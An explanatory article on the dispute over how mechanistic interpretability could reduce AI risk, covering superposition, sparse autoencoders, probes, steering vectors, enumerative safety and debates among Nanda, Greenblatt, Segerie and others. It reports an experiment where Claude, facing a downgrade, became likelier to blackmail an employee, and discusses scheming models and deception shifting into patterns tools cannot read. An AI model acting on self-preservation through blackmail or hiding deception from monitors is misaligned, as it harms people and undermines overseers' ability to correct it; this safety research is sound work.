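# The dispute over how mechanistic interpretability is supposed to make AI safer

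## What mechanistic interpretability is and what a theory of impact claims

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that explains a neural network's behaviour through its internal parts and computations. Its most ambitious goal is to reverse engineer a trained network by recovering the full algorithm it runs. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) refer to a description as explicit as pseudocode, the shorthand programmers use to sketch a program. Much of the motivation comes from AI safety, because a model with hidden aims could behave well in every test its developers devise, but examining its internals might still expose those aims.

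People have disagreed since at least 2022 about whether and how mechanistic interpretability research lowers the risks of advanced AI. They disagree about how much of a network anyone can understand, how much understanding a given purpose needs, and whether methods that take less effort would work as well.

### What researchers can see and change

A neural network consists of simulated neurons and a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how strongly each neuron affects others. Engineers choose the layout and the training data. A training procedure then adjusts the weights in small steps to improve the outputs, which for a language model means predicting the next piece of text more accurately. Nobody writes the rules that the finished network follows. A 2026 overview of the field on the blog Astral Codex Ten repeats the usual slogan that large language models are "grown,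 not built".

Neural networks are hard to understand even though researchers can access their internals. *Decomposing Language Models into Understandable Components*, from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, points out that an experimenter can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and try any input. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, whose *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) is the fullest attack on the field's safety claims, accepts that experimenters therefore have far more control than a neuroscientist with a brain scanner.

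Researchers lack a good unit of analysis. Single neurons are the obvious candidate, but they mostly don't work. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers instead look for features. A feature is a pattern in a model's internal activity that, on their reading, represents one property or concept. They usually assume that the pattern is a direction, meaning a fixed mixture of neurons whose strength shows how far the property is present. The definition of a feature is not fully settled. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considered three working definitions and leaned towards one without committing to it.

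### Three features in two neurons

A single neuron can respond to both Korean text and citations. The leading hypothesis for why this happens is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons.

For example, two neurons could represent three features (Korean text, citations and dialogue) as directions pointing to the corners of an equilateral triangle. Korean text sets the neurons to (1, 0), citations to (−0.5, 0.87) and dialogue to (−0.5, −0.87). If several features are active, their values add up. Reading a feature back means multiplying each neuron value by the corresponding number in that feature's direction, adding the products, and replacing any negative result with zero. Elhage and colleagues used this read-out, x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where W holds the directions, ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and the constant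 b is set to zero here.

| Active features | Neuron values | Korean read-out | Citations read-out | Dialogue read-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Citations | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dialogue | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Korean and citations | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A feature that is active alone is recovered perfectly, because the ReLU removes its overlap of −0.5 with each of the other two. Two features active together are recovered at half strength, and three cancel out entirely. This damage is called interference, and it matters little if features are sparse (rarely active). If each is active on one input in a hundred, independently of the others, exactly two are active together on about three inputs in ten thousand. For three equally important and equally sparse features, the triangle is the best arrangement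 Elhage and colleagues found.

The table also shows the problem with studying neurons one at a time, since a value of −0.5 on the first neuron could mean either citations or dialogue. Real networks have far more room for this kind of packing, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons. As Elhage and colleagues said, it is unclear how far the tidy geometry carries over to real networks.

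### How a sparse autoencoder tries to separate them

In the example the directions were given. In a real model researchers see only the neuron values and have to work back to the features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that they train for this purpose: it rewrites a model's activity as a few active features out of a very large set. In the version of Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, the activity x goes in, the autoencoder computes a list of feature strengths c, and from c alone it builds a reconstruction x̂. Training minimises

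L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The left-hand term, the reconstruction error, is the squared distance between the original activity and the rebuilt version. It keeps the features faithful to the model's activity. The other term, the sparsity penalty, adds up the strengths of all the active features and multiplies the sum by α, a number the researchers choose. This penalizes explanations that use many features more than those that use few.

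The triangle shows why the penalty is needed. Suppose the autoencoder learned four directions that run up and down the two neurons' own axes. It could rebuild each single-feature row of the table without error, but citations would need two entries, with strengths 0.5 and 0.87, and the penalty would be 1.37α. With the three true directions, the same row needs one entry of strength 1, and the penalty is α. Both solutions reconstruct the row perfectly, so only the penalty favours the true directions. Cunningham and colleagues found that a larger α made reconstruction less accurate. They also fixed the length of every feature direction, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions, without finding better directions.

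The features come without labels, so researchers label them by looking at the texts that activate them, or have a language model do it. The model writes a description of the feature and uses it to predict the feature's activity on other texts. The description is then scored by how well the predictions match the actual activity. Once methods could produce long lists of labelled features, some people hoped to check such a list for anything dangerous, an idea called enumerative safety.

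### Circuits, probes and steering vectors

A circuit is a set of connected features or components that together carry out one computation. In the standard example, a model should complete "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to" with "Bob". Cunningham and colleagues used activation patching to find the features that matter here. They ran a model on a variant with Vanessa in Bob's place, saved its internal activity, and copied selected features from that run into the run on the original sentence. If a copied feature moves the answer towards "Vanessa", it helps to carry the name. A full circuit analysis maps which parts pass what information to which others, and this requires a great deal of understanding. Wang and colleagues produced such a map in 2022 for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Segerie thinks a proper explanation of it would take a three-hour video,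 and notes that it explains how the model chooses between two names but not why it considers those names at all. More recent "attribution graphs" trace why a model gave one particular answer. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes interference among a network's connections as a central obstacle to moving from explaining single answers to explaining the model as a whole.

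Probes require much less, only a set of labelled examples. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one property from a model's internal activity. In a three-neuron example from Astral Codex Ten, researchers average the activity over many texts about cats, get something like (0.8, 0, 0.35), and treat that as the cat direction. They then check how closely the activity on a new text lines up with it. Probes also tell researchers less. A cat probe doesn't explain how the model answers a hard veterinary question, and it may miss kinds of cat talk that were absent from the examples.

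A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activity to change its behaviour. They often compute it by the same averaging that produces a probe. In one Anthropic experiment, Claude faced a severe downgrade and found emails revealing that the employee responsible had had an affair. Adding a "desperation" direction made blackmail more likely, while adding a "calm" direction made the model more likely to accept the decision. Researchers can apply such a vector with hardly any understanding of the model, but predicting its side effects can require a lot. When Anthropic blocked features for security risks and unsafe code in Claude Mythos Preview, hoping to make it less reckless, the model became more aggressive, apparently because those features were part of the computation that had restrained it.

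How much understanding is needed also depends on what the result is for. *Impact stories for model internals* (2023), written for a workshop of AI researchers, distinguishes how much human understanding an application needs from how much of the model it must cover. A crude method is useful if it finds one dangerous capability, but showing that no such capability exists requires a search that is extremely thorough, or rigorous enough to put a bound on the danger. A probe can therefore be good enough to raise an alarm but nowhere near good enough to certify a model as safe. The paper also raises the question of whether an application needs model internals at all, since prompting and further training can change a model's behaviour too.

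### A theory of impact as a chain

A theory of impact, which some writers call a "theory of change", states the steps by which a piece of research would reduce risk. The best-known collection for this field is Neel Nanda's *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022). One of its entries is auditing for deception, in which researchers examine a trained model for signs that it is deceiving people.

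1. Researchers use an interpretability tool on a trained model and find deception.
2. The people who decide about the model believe the finding.
3. They repair the model or hold it back.
4. The risk to the world falls as a result.

A tool for detecting deception may miss it or raise a false alarm. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found features related to lying and power-seeking in a commercial Claude model. They warned against reading much into these features, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. For example, a deception feature might be active only because the model is reading a spy novel.

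Getting decision-makers to believe the evidence is a weak step for the same reason. An executive with a launch date will hear that the model's activity was strong along a direction researchers have labelled "deception". The executive could easily dismiss anything short of an explicit plan to do harm.

If the finding does persuade people, repairing the model is still hard. Developers could train it until the tool stops detecting deception, but this may only shift the deception into patterns that the tool cannot read. Retraining from scratch may well produce the same fault if nobody knows what caused it. Withholding the model avoids these difficulties, but another developer with similar methods may then release a similar model unchecked. The overall risk falls only if the finding also convinces competitors, the first developer has enough of a lead to try again, or audits of this kind are common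 practice across the industry.

Each uncertain step lowers the chance that the whole chain succeeds. If, for illustration, each of the four steps had a 70 per cent chance of success given that the earlier ones succeeded, the whole chain would succeed about 24 per cent of the time. Even that figure assumes that there is a deceptive model to find and that no easier test would have caught it. But an audit can also help without finding anything, for instance if rivals who know about it feel less pressure to race.

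Some of the researchers Nanda discussed the list with preferred a different chain, in which the same tools are used during training so that it never produces a deceptive model. Nobody then has to persuade an executive after the fact. Nanda doubted that a tool would stay reliable if used this way, since training would push the model towards whatever internal patterns the tool scores well, whether or not they are deceptive. A finished model that has never had feedback on its internals should be easier to interpret. Auditing a finished model was the most controversial of the group's highly rated entries.

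### From the 2022 list to the tools of 2026

- March 2022: Nanda, then at Anthropic, published the list, which counted 19 arguments and took, by Nanda's own account, one to three hours to write.
- August 2023: Segerie's critique appeared. It began as a reply to Nanda's list and grew into a case against nearly every theory of impact then in circulation.
- September and October 2023: Cunningham and colleagues reported interpretable features from small open language models. Bricken and colleagues then split a layer of 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 features, and enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders took hold.
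- May 2024: Templeton and colleagues scaled the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, with up to 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token (a word or piece of a word). One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in text and in pictures.
- 2025: In March Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple probes at detecting harmful requests, and gave research on them a lower priority. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, also got similar results from simpler methods on several tasks. In December Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced the team's move from ambitious reverse engineering to specific safety problems, while *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defended the older goal.
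- 2026: Doubts about sparse autoencoders continued, with *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finding that three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9 per cent of the known features in an artificial test. Meanwhile researchers had new tools. An activation verbalizer is a language model that describes another model's activity in plain English. A natural language autoencoder turns activity into text and the text back into activity. The Jacobian lens averages over many prompts to find the direction that most pushes a model towards saying a given word. Astral Codex Ten found these exciting but limited: a verbalizer is itself a black box, for one thing, and tends to guess when it has no good answer.

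## The ambitious case for understanding a whole model

The ambitious case starts from the claims people would most like to make about a powerful model. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) gives two examples: that a model will never lie and never manipulate us. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, was among the first to study the insides of neural networks systematically.

Machine learning rarely supports a claim with "never" in it. Let h(x) be 1 if a model deliberately deceives someone on input x, and 0 if it does not. Testing estimates an average over inputs drawn from some distribution D,

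E_{x∼D}[h(x)]

but the safety claim is that h(x) = 0 for every x. Suppose a developer runs a million test conversations and finds no deception. With 95 per cent confidence, the true rate is below about three in a million. A model that goes on to hold a billion conversations could therefore still deceive people about 3,000 times. Even this bound assumes that the real conversations resemble the tests. If a model behaves well until it reads proof that its developer has gone bankrupt, it will pass every test that contains no such proof, and more testing won't help unless somebody thinks of that case.

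### Checking the parts instead of the situations

Elhage and colleagues proposed a way round this in 2022, in a passage on strategy near the end of their paper on superposition. Nobody can go through every possible input, but it might be possible to go through every feature. There may be a great many features, but the number is finite, and training has already fixed them. Whatever a finished model does in a situation that nobody has imagined, it does with the parts it has. Written out as premises, the argument for enumerative safety runs roughly like this:

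1. The safety claim covers every input, including inputs that nobody has tried.
2. Testing supports claims only about the inputs tried and others like them.
3. On every input, the model's behaviour comes from its features and the circuits that connect them.
4. Researchers can list all the features and trace all the circuits.
5. For each circuit, researchers can tell whether it would carry out deliberate deception.
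6. So if they find no such circuit, the model will not deliberately deceive anyone on any input.

The conclusion depends on the word "all" in premise 4. If the list is incomplete, researchers can say only that the features they found are harmless, and a dangerous one may be among those they missed. Elhage and colleagues therefore wanted a "universal quantifier", logic's term for "for all", over the basic units of the network's computation. They also hoped it would help with "unknown unknowns", meaning faults that nobody knows to look for. Someone working through a complete list would eventually reach such a fault without having to think of it first, as a tester must.

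The argument has to cover circuits as well as features because a deception feature can be active when the model isn't deceiving anyone, as with the spy novel. Including circuits makes the job much bigger. A billion features, for example, would form about 500 million billion pairs, and a circuit can involve many more than two features.

Olah described the idea as a "north star" but called it vague and highly speculative, with a significant chance of not working. Critics have since attacked several of the premises, but in 2022 the obvious obstacle was premise 4.

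### Why superposition blocks the list

In a network without superposition, every feature has its own neuron, so researchers can list the features by listing the neurons. This method fails when there is superposition. In the triangle example, listing the two neurons would not reveal the three features.

Conversely, if researchers had a complete list of feature directions, they could very probably express the network's activity as that of a larger network with one neuron per feature. Elhage and colleagues therefore treated listing the features and "solving superposition" as one problem, and saw three ways to approach it.

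Developers could train models that have no superposition. In the toy models, a penalty on the total activity of the neurons easily removed it, though the models then performed worse. The loss in performance would probably be large in a real language model, because superposition lets the model store a vast number of rare facts. Elhage and colleagues noted that language models contain facts about several members of their team, whose names presumably make up far less than one in a million tokens. They thought that "mixture of experts" models might reduce the loss. Such a model switches on only some blocks of neurons for any given input, so it can have more neurons for the same amount of computation and has less need to represent several features with the same neuron.

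Alternatively, researchers could take an ordinary model and find the directions afterwards, which is what sparse autoencoders later tried to do. The model keeps its performance, but nobody knows how many features there are, so nobody can tell when the list is complete. The computation is also enormous. Elhage and colleagues imagined starting from a table of millions of neurons by billions of tokens and breaking it down into something perhaps a thousand times larger. The remaining option was to combine the two approaches by reducing superposition during training to make the later decoding easier.

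"Toy Models of Superposition" reports one hopeful result: superposition in the toy models vanished abruptly at a threshold, which suggests that developers could remove it completely if they accepted the tradeoffs. The paper rejects the shortcut of studying a model on one narrow kind of input at a time, because a safety claim has to hold across all inputs, including kinds that were absent from training. Each narrow slice is easier to read only because features that occur together tend to interfere less.

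Solving superposition would still leave a list of features far too long for anyone to read. Olah hoped the features would turn out to be organised, so that people could understand them as they can a large database, despite its many entries. Some evidence for this came from language models that have neurons for "token X in language Y", where one description covers a whole family of neurons. Olah accepted that AI systems might have to do much of the reading, but worried about relying on one AI to check another.

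Olah thought researchers could too easily be misled if they responded to these difficulties by skipping the list and looking directly for what they feared. A vision model may have a detector for dog heads in one layer and detectors for snouts, fur and eyes in the layer before. A probe trained to find dog heads will also succeed in the earlier layer, because snouts, fur and eyes together predict a dog head very well, even though the model has not yet combined them. Someone who expects to find a deception detector could similarly mistake features that predict deception for the detector itself. Olah wanted an account of the small parts that researchers could use to check any larger claim, much as mathematicians rarely work from axioms but can return to them in a dispute.

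### Amodei's goal for 2027

In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He compared the goal to an MRI scan. A scan of a new model would have a high chance of revealing tendencies to lie or seek power, as well as weaknesses that let users get past its safeguards. Developers would treat the problem and scan again, as a doctor does with a patient.

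A scan of this kind would give less assurance than enumerative safety. It would find most problems with high probability, whereas a complete list is meant to show that a certain kind of problem is absent. Amodei also thought that partial progress would help, because each advance makes faults easier to diagnose. But coverage was still low. Amodei guessed that even a small model has a billion or more features, so the about 30 million found in Claude 3 Sonnet would be at most about 3 per cent of the total. Researchers had traced only a small number of circuits by hand, out of an expected several million.

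Amodei saw the work as urgent because powerful AI might arrive before interpretability was ready. He would "bet strongly" on interpretability reaching the MRI stage within five to ten years, but thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. The company's target was considerably earlier than the date its chief executive was confident about. Amodei wanted more researchers to join the field, and argued that export controls on chips could give democracies a lead of a year or two and that they could use part of it to get interpretability ready.

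The closest official follow-up is in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), which does not repeat the 2027 target. In February 2026 the company set a broader alignment goal, due by 1 October and preserved in its *Previous goals* (2026). As part of that goal, Anthropic would use interpretability in its assessments of new models to provide meaningful information beyond what behavioural tests showed. It had high confidence in meeting the rest of the goal but only moderate confidence in this part, and warned that interpretability work on a new model might take longer than the time available before release.

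On 19 October 2026 Anthropic reported that interpretability had become an important part of these assessments and that all its recent system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models, included interpretability evidence. It had also tried its safety arguments on deliberately misaligned models, though less extensively than planned. In the same update, it retired the goal in its existing form while it considered which alignment goals are most effective.

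With 2027 less than a month away, Anthropic regularly uses interpretability. That is progress since 2025, but it doesn't show whether the tools reliably detect most problems. Knowing that would require an independent count of the problems in a model, including the ones the tools missed.

### Understanding as a debugger

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, gave a different defence of full understanding in December 2025, around the time Google DeepMind's team was moving to more modest aims. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao compares understanding a model to debugging software. Programmers can add lines that print a few values, rerun a faulty program and guess at the cause, but each run gives only a little information and the overall picture may be wrong. With a debugger, they can stop the program and look at everything inside it, and they often see at once that several of their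 assumptions were mistaken. Gao expects the same benefit with AI, especially when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour. For example, a model that is scheming, meaning that it pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing others, may act exactly like one that does share them.

Gao also wants knowledge that will outlast today's models. If nobody knows why a safety technique works, nobody can tell when it will stop working. Gao likens using such a technique to fixing a program by switching settings on and off until the bug disappears. Developers who know why a technique works have a better chance of noticing that a new kind of model will break it.

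Gao disputes the common complaint that nobody can measure whether ambitious work is succeeding, and offers two tests. In the first, researchers write an explanation of when a feature is active, replace the feature's real activity with the explanation's predictions, and see whether the model gets worse. In the second, they disrupt everything outside a proposed circuit and see whether the behaviour survives. The strictest versions that Gao's colleagues can think of give every existing technique a score of exactly zero, which shows how far away full understanding is. Researchers therefore measure progress with weaker versions and tighten them over time.

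Gao's main evidence of progress is that the circuits used to explain a model's behaviour have become much smaller. The 2022 map of how GPT-2 small chooses between two names contained more than two dozen attention heads, components that move information between words, each with 64 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, the team got these results by training new models designed to be easier to interpret, and neurons picked at random from those models are much harder to understand than the ones in the chosen circuits. Gao proposes an interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, as the next milestone, but concedes that fully understanding neural networks might be impossible.

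The most searching objection in the comments on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* concerns the meaning of "full understanding". If it means that one person can answer any question about a model, it is out of reach, because models absorb more of the world's detail than any human can hold. Giving the person a long time for each question doesn't solve the problem, because being certain of an answer requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it. A weaker aim might be answers that are much more reliable than those of simpler methods. The commenter had once been more hopeful about this version, but networks often compensate when researchers disable a part, which makes it hard to establish what the part was for. The commenter also wondered why anyone would still call this weaker aim ambitious, but wanted the work to continue because it may carry over better to very different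 AI systems.

Another commenter argued that simpler methods are limited because selecting or training models against a warning signal makes the signal less reliable. Nanda had the same concern about tools used during training. If developers understood the cause of a problem, they could correct it directly, and a deeper understanding might be harder for a model to evade. This may be a better argument for the ambitious programme than debugging. The commenter called current approaches promising only in that they might produce results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI.

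Work towards the ambitious goal continued in 2026, some of it on very small models. Posts that link to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* include a June report on a workshop about statistical physics for ambitious interpretability, and *AlgZoo*, a January post about uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), compared with about 117 million in GPT-1. Goodfire, an interpretability company, states the aim more optimistically in *on optimism for interpretability*. It wants developers to engineer a model's internal mechanisms deliberately instead of reacting to faults, and it expects interpreting models such as Evo 2, which was trained on genomes, to lead to scientific discoveries.

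### How much would researchers have to explain?

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put numbers on ambitious success in 2023. Greenblatt was discussing bottom-up work, which starts from neurons or circuits and builds towards an account of the whole, and thought that it probably has to succeed very ambitiously to be useful. For anything less, simpler top-down methods such as probes had a clearer path to being useful. Greenblatt's picture of success had four elements:

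- Researchers divide the model into parts, and can almost always understand a part picked at random.
- Their explanation accounts for 90 per cent of the optimisation that training applied to that part.
- They can combine these explanations into an account of the whole model.
- They can use that account to answer questions such as whether the model is deceptive.

Greenblatt expected the full explanation to be long. Even using human concepts, it would probably be at most 1,000 times shorter than the model. For a model with a trillion parameters, that means at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages.

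Choosing parts at random prevents researchers from showing only the ones that happen to make sense, and it could also make a partial search informative. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on a later debate, suggested that the important question is how much of a model takes part in the scheming. If 1 per cent of its circuits do, and researchers can recognise them, 300 randomly chosen circuits will include at least one about 95 per cent of the time. If only one circuit in a million does, researchers would need to examine about three million for the same chance.

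The 90 per cent is much stricter than it sounds. Researchers often report the share of "loss", a measure of how badly a model predicts text, that an explanation recovers. They replace part of the model with a substitute that follows their explanation, then compare the resulting loss with the losses of the intact model and a crude baseline. Greenblatt's measure is instead the amount of training needed to produce a model as good as the one built from the explanation. The two measures differ greatly because early training improves a model much more than later training does.

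Suppose a finished model has a loss of 2, a baseline that predicts from word frequency alone has a loss of 7.5, and loss is proportional to training compute raised to the power −0.05. An explanation of the whole model would then score as follows.

| Loss recovered | Resulting loss | Share of the training compute needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.75 | 0.000003% |
| 90% | 2.55 | 0.8% |
| 95% | 2.275 | 8% |
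| 98% | 2.11 | 34% |
| 99% | 2.055 | 58% |
| 99.8% | 2.011 | 90% |

In this example, an explanation that recovers 90 per cent of the loss is only as good as a model trained with less than a hundredth of the compute. To meet Greenblatt's standard, it would have to recover 99.8 per cent. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but Greenblatt also thought the standard required recovering well above 99 per cent. One of the field's best-known results, an account of the neurons that detect curves in a vision model, recovered about half the loss. Greenblatt guessed that this amounted to well under 10 per cent of the optimisation.

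### The December 2023 debate

Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research, defended a standard of this kind against Neel Nanda in a published conversation, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), which also included Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. Shlegeris pointed out that on the usual measure GPT-2 small is most of the way to GPT-4, a vastly more capable model. An explanation can therefore score well without covering anything that makes GPT-4 more capable. Greenblatt roughly estimated that an explanation of GPT-4 that recovers less than 98 per cent of the loss describes a model no better than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. If only the stronger model has the dangerous abilities, the explanation could miss all of them.

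The same problem arises with a single neuron. Nanda had cited a neuron that responds to French text as a sign that models contain understandable structure. Greenblatt and Shlegeris replied that a model may have many such neurons, which can't all have the same function. The description "it detects French" may be true of each neuron but leave out most of what that neuron contributes.

Nanda found the comparison with GPT-3.5 compelling but did not accept the 99 per cent standard. The stronger model's advantage is probably uneven. It may get a few crucial things right that the weaker one gets wrong, in which case researchers could study those directly. Some of the missing performance might come from the crude way experimenters replace parts of a model rather than from a hidden algorithm. Nanda's best example of an explained component was an attention head in GPT-2 small that discourages the model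 from repeating earlier words. The explanation of that head recovered 77 per cent of its effect, and a more specific version recovered 30–40 per cent. However, Nanda largely agreed with the critics about enumerative safety, which would need something like 99.9 per cent, and was pessimistic about getting there.

Greenblatt doubted that even a complete explanation would be enough, because researchers might understand every piece of a huge program and still miss a scheme that arises from how the pieces interact. Even if the field did well, Greenblatt did not expect its evidence to shift the odds against deception by more than a factor of ten. Evidence that a model is deceptive would be easier to get, since one input that makes it attempt a takeover is convincing by itself. Greenblatt still thought the field a reasonable bet for some resources.

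Part of the disagreement is about whether explanations of models are messy because the models are messy or because the methods are poor. In the comments, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind observed that a circuit has to include a large fraction of the model to recover 99 per cent of the loss. He suspected that better methods would not change this, because the models really are that messy. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thought the methods were just primitive. If Shah is right, understanding a whole model in human terms may be impossible however good the tools become. Shah was still optimistic about interpretability, because it might not need to meet the 99 per cent standard to be useful.

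Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, went further, replying that most people in the field do not depend on explaining nearly everything in a model, even if they sometimes say otherwise when asked. In Marks's example, a model has one feature for "this is true" and another for "humans believe this". The two agree on any statement that people can label, so a probe trained on those labels might learn either one. Researchers could address this without explaining the rest of the model. They could find all the features that fit the labels and trust a statement only if every one of them indicates that it is true, or they could look at where each feature gets its input and discard those that depend on the model's reasoning about people.

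Greenblatt agreed that this could reduce the risk substantially, though it probably wouldn't solve the problem for very powerful models. But Greenblatt doubted that the features would be so tidy, and thought researchers might find 30,000 that all look somewhat like truth, with no clear line between the real ones and the others. Marks pointed to an experiment that improved an image classifier by removing the parts that seemed to respond to misleading cues such as the background, even though the researchers had only a vague idea of how those parts worked. Greenblatt suspected that the task was easy enough to do with much of the model removed, and that a simpler method might have worked as well.

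## The case that interpretability can help in many separate ways

Marks said that most researchers do not depend on explaining nearly everything in a model. If so, they must expect to be useful in some other way. Nanda had collected their reasons in March 2022, in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, and many of them require much less than a complete account of a model.

The list records arguments Nanda had heard from other people. Several came from a post about Chris Olah's views by Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher. Nanda called the list scattered and early-stage, and expected he could cut the number of entries substantially with some effort.

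Nanda announced 19 arguments, but his list now has 20, the number Segerie counted when answering them in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. The last entry, which Nanda credits to Tao Lin, is probably the extra one, because Nanda's published ratings cover only the other 19. One entry also has two sub-entries, so counting every item gives 22.

The ratings came from a small discussion group whose members scored each entry out of ten. General help for alignment research ranked highest, followed by auditing for deception, auditing in general, and evidence for or against theories of how AI could go wrong. Regulation and cooperation between developers ranked lowest. Nanda warned against taking the scores seriously, and one commenter on the post was much keener on cooperation than the group.

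### Six kinds of help

Nanda left the entries as a single long list. Sorted by how they would reduce risk, 19 of the 20 fit into six families.

| Family | Entries | Steps it needs | Would partial understanding do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing a finished model | Auditing; auditing for deception; training AIs to interpret other AIs | Find the fault; convince whoever decides; repair or withhold the model; stop others from releasing a similar one | Yes for finding a fault, no for clearing a model |
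| Changing training | General help for alignment research; better human feedback; checking each stage as a model helps to train its successor; a tool in the training objective; intervening during training; auditing a training run | Notice the fault or its cause early; change the training; confirm that the fault has gone and is not just hidden | Often, for diagnosis and early warning; a tool in the training objective has to cover much more |
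| Predicting future systems | Better prediction; evidence about theories of how AI could go wrong; forecasting sudden jumps | Find a mechanism in today's models; show that it carries over to later ones; act on the forecast | Yes |
| Coordination and regulation | Cooperation between developers; norms; regulation; examples that persuade sceptics or support a slowdown | Build tools that outsiders trust; get developers to share results; agree on what follows from a bad result | Yes for showing a danger, rarely for proving safety to a rival |
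| The culture of machine learning | Better understanding of failures; making ignorance more obvious | Get researchers to expect explanations; have them build or release models more carefully as a result | Yes |
| Extracting knowledge | Microscope AI; eliciting latent knowledge | Train a model that knows something people do not; get the knowledge out; use it | Yes, if researchers can isolate the relevant part |

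The remaining entry is that the field may not need a theory of impact, because it is hard to imagine a world where understanding these systems would not help. This argument has no steps that anyone could check, and the discussion group ranked it fifteenth of 19. But in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, Nanda said he was most convinced by a version of it, which is that people are probably safer when they understand a dangerous thing.

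### How far partial understanding would go

In July 2022, *How interpretability can be impactful* took up most of Nanda's ideas and worked out what each would require of interpretability tools. Auditing a finished model requires the most if the aim is to show that the model is safe, because a fault could be in any part of it. Auditors could make the task easier in two ways. They could accept false alarms, since a test that fails some safe models but never passes a dangerous one is still useful, though the developer may have to train more models before one passes. Or they could look only for deception, and if they could show that it can arise only in one particular module of the network, they would have to understand only that module.

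An honest model might turn deceptive after release, for example when new information corrects a mistake in its reasoning. Auditors would therefore need to know the model's goals as well as whether it is deceiving anyone now. Nanda set a lower standard for auditing for deception, which he saw as a fallback in case interpretability was harder than he hoped. Even then, he thought, looking at random parts of a model might turn something up.

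Checks during training can catch a fault before the model learns to hide it. Developers can also abandon a bad run early, which leaves money for more attempts. They might not need to detect deception itself. A model whose goals concern only its current task has no reason to deceive people now for a later advantage, so developers could watch for the point where its goals extend to later outcomes. If deception takes at least another 10,000 training steps to develop after that, a check every 10,000 steps would be enough, provided that the tool recognises the warning sign. However, models without longer-term goals may perform too poorly to compete.

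Partial understanding is more useful for prediction, because one well-understood mechanism can be evidence for or against a theory. Nanda's example was the induction head, a component that helps a model continue a pattern it has already seen in the text. Induction heads appear suddenly during training, along with an abrupt gain in ability, which suggests that other abilities might arrive suddenly too. Segerie replied that ordinary tests had already revealed the gain. A commenter who came to see prediction as the most valuable use wanted researchers to work out how models generalise, for example whether training gives a model one goal that it pursues everywhere or many goals that different situations trigger. Some properties may appear only in models close to human-level ability, which could leave researchers little time to learn from them.

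A single example of a deceptive model could persuade sceptics or help bring about a slowdown. Building trust between rival developers would take more, because each would want evidence that the other's model is safe. Developers would also have to publish what the tools found, and one commenter thought it plausible that the tools would exist but the results would stay private. Publishing could also speed up an AI race. Another commenter cited a mathematical model in which information about competitors can make a team speed up or slow down, depending on where the competitors stand.

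The proposed cultural benefits require only a few good examples of interpretability. In Olah's analogy, people who have only seen bridges made by piling up wood may see no danger in a bigger one. Once they have watched someone analyse a bridge's structure, they will notice when nobody has done so. But the same understanding could help developers build more powerful models, so one commenter thought a better-informed field would be a bad outcome. Another pointed to a finding that the deeper layers of a GPT model matter less for storing facts, which might let developers shrink those layers and save computation.

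Microscope AI means studying a model instead of using it. Developers would train a model on a complex task, learn how it does the task and then do it themselves, so nobody would have to release an AI that acts on its own. Olah agreed that this would probably not be competitive with AI systems that act directly, and saw it as an unlikely route with a high payoff. Segerie doubted in 2023 that anyone could learn radically new things from a network's internals, but there is now at least one example. Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues found chess problems that AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, could solve and grandmasters could not, and used the problems to teach the grandmasters, who included former world champions, a strategic concept that the program had developed. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no other case in which anyone had extracted superhuman knowledge from a model. The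 chess study had taken a lot of work, and chess is in many ways an easy subject for this kind of research.

Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a model to report what it knows, including on questions where people can't check the answer. Lin suggested favouring models whose behaviour has a short explanation. An honest model looks up a fact and reports it, while a model that turns the fact into what people would like to hear takes an extra step, so its explanation should be longer. But a commenter pointed out that a model that imitates human judgement might never look up the fact. The dishonest model's explanation then wouldn't necessarily be longer.

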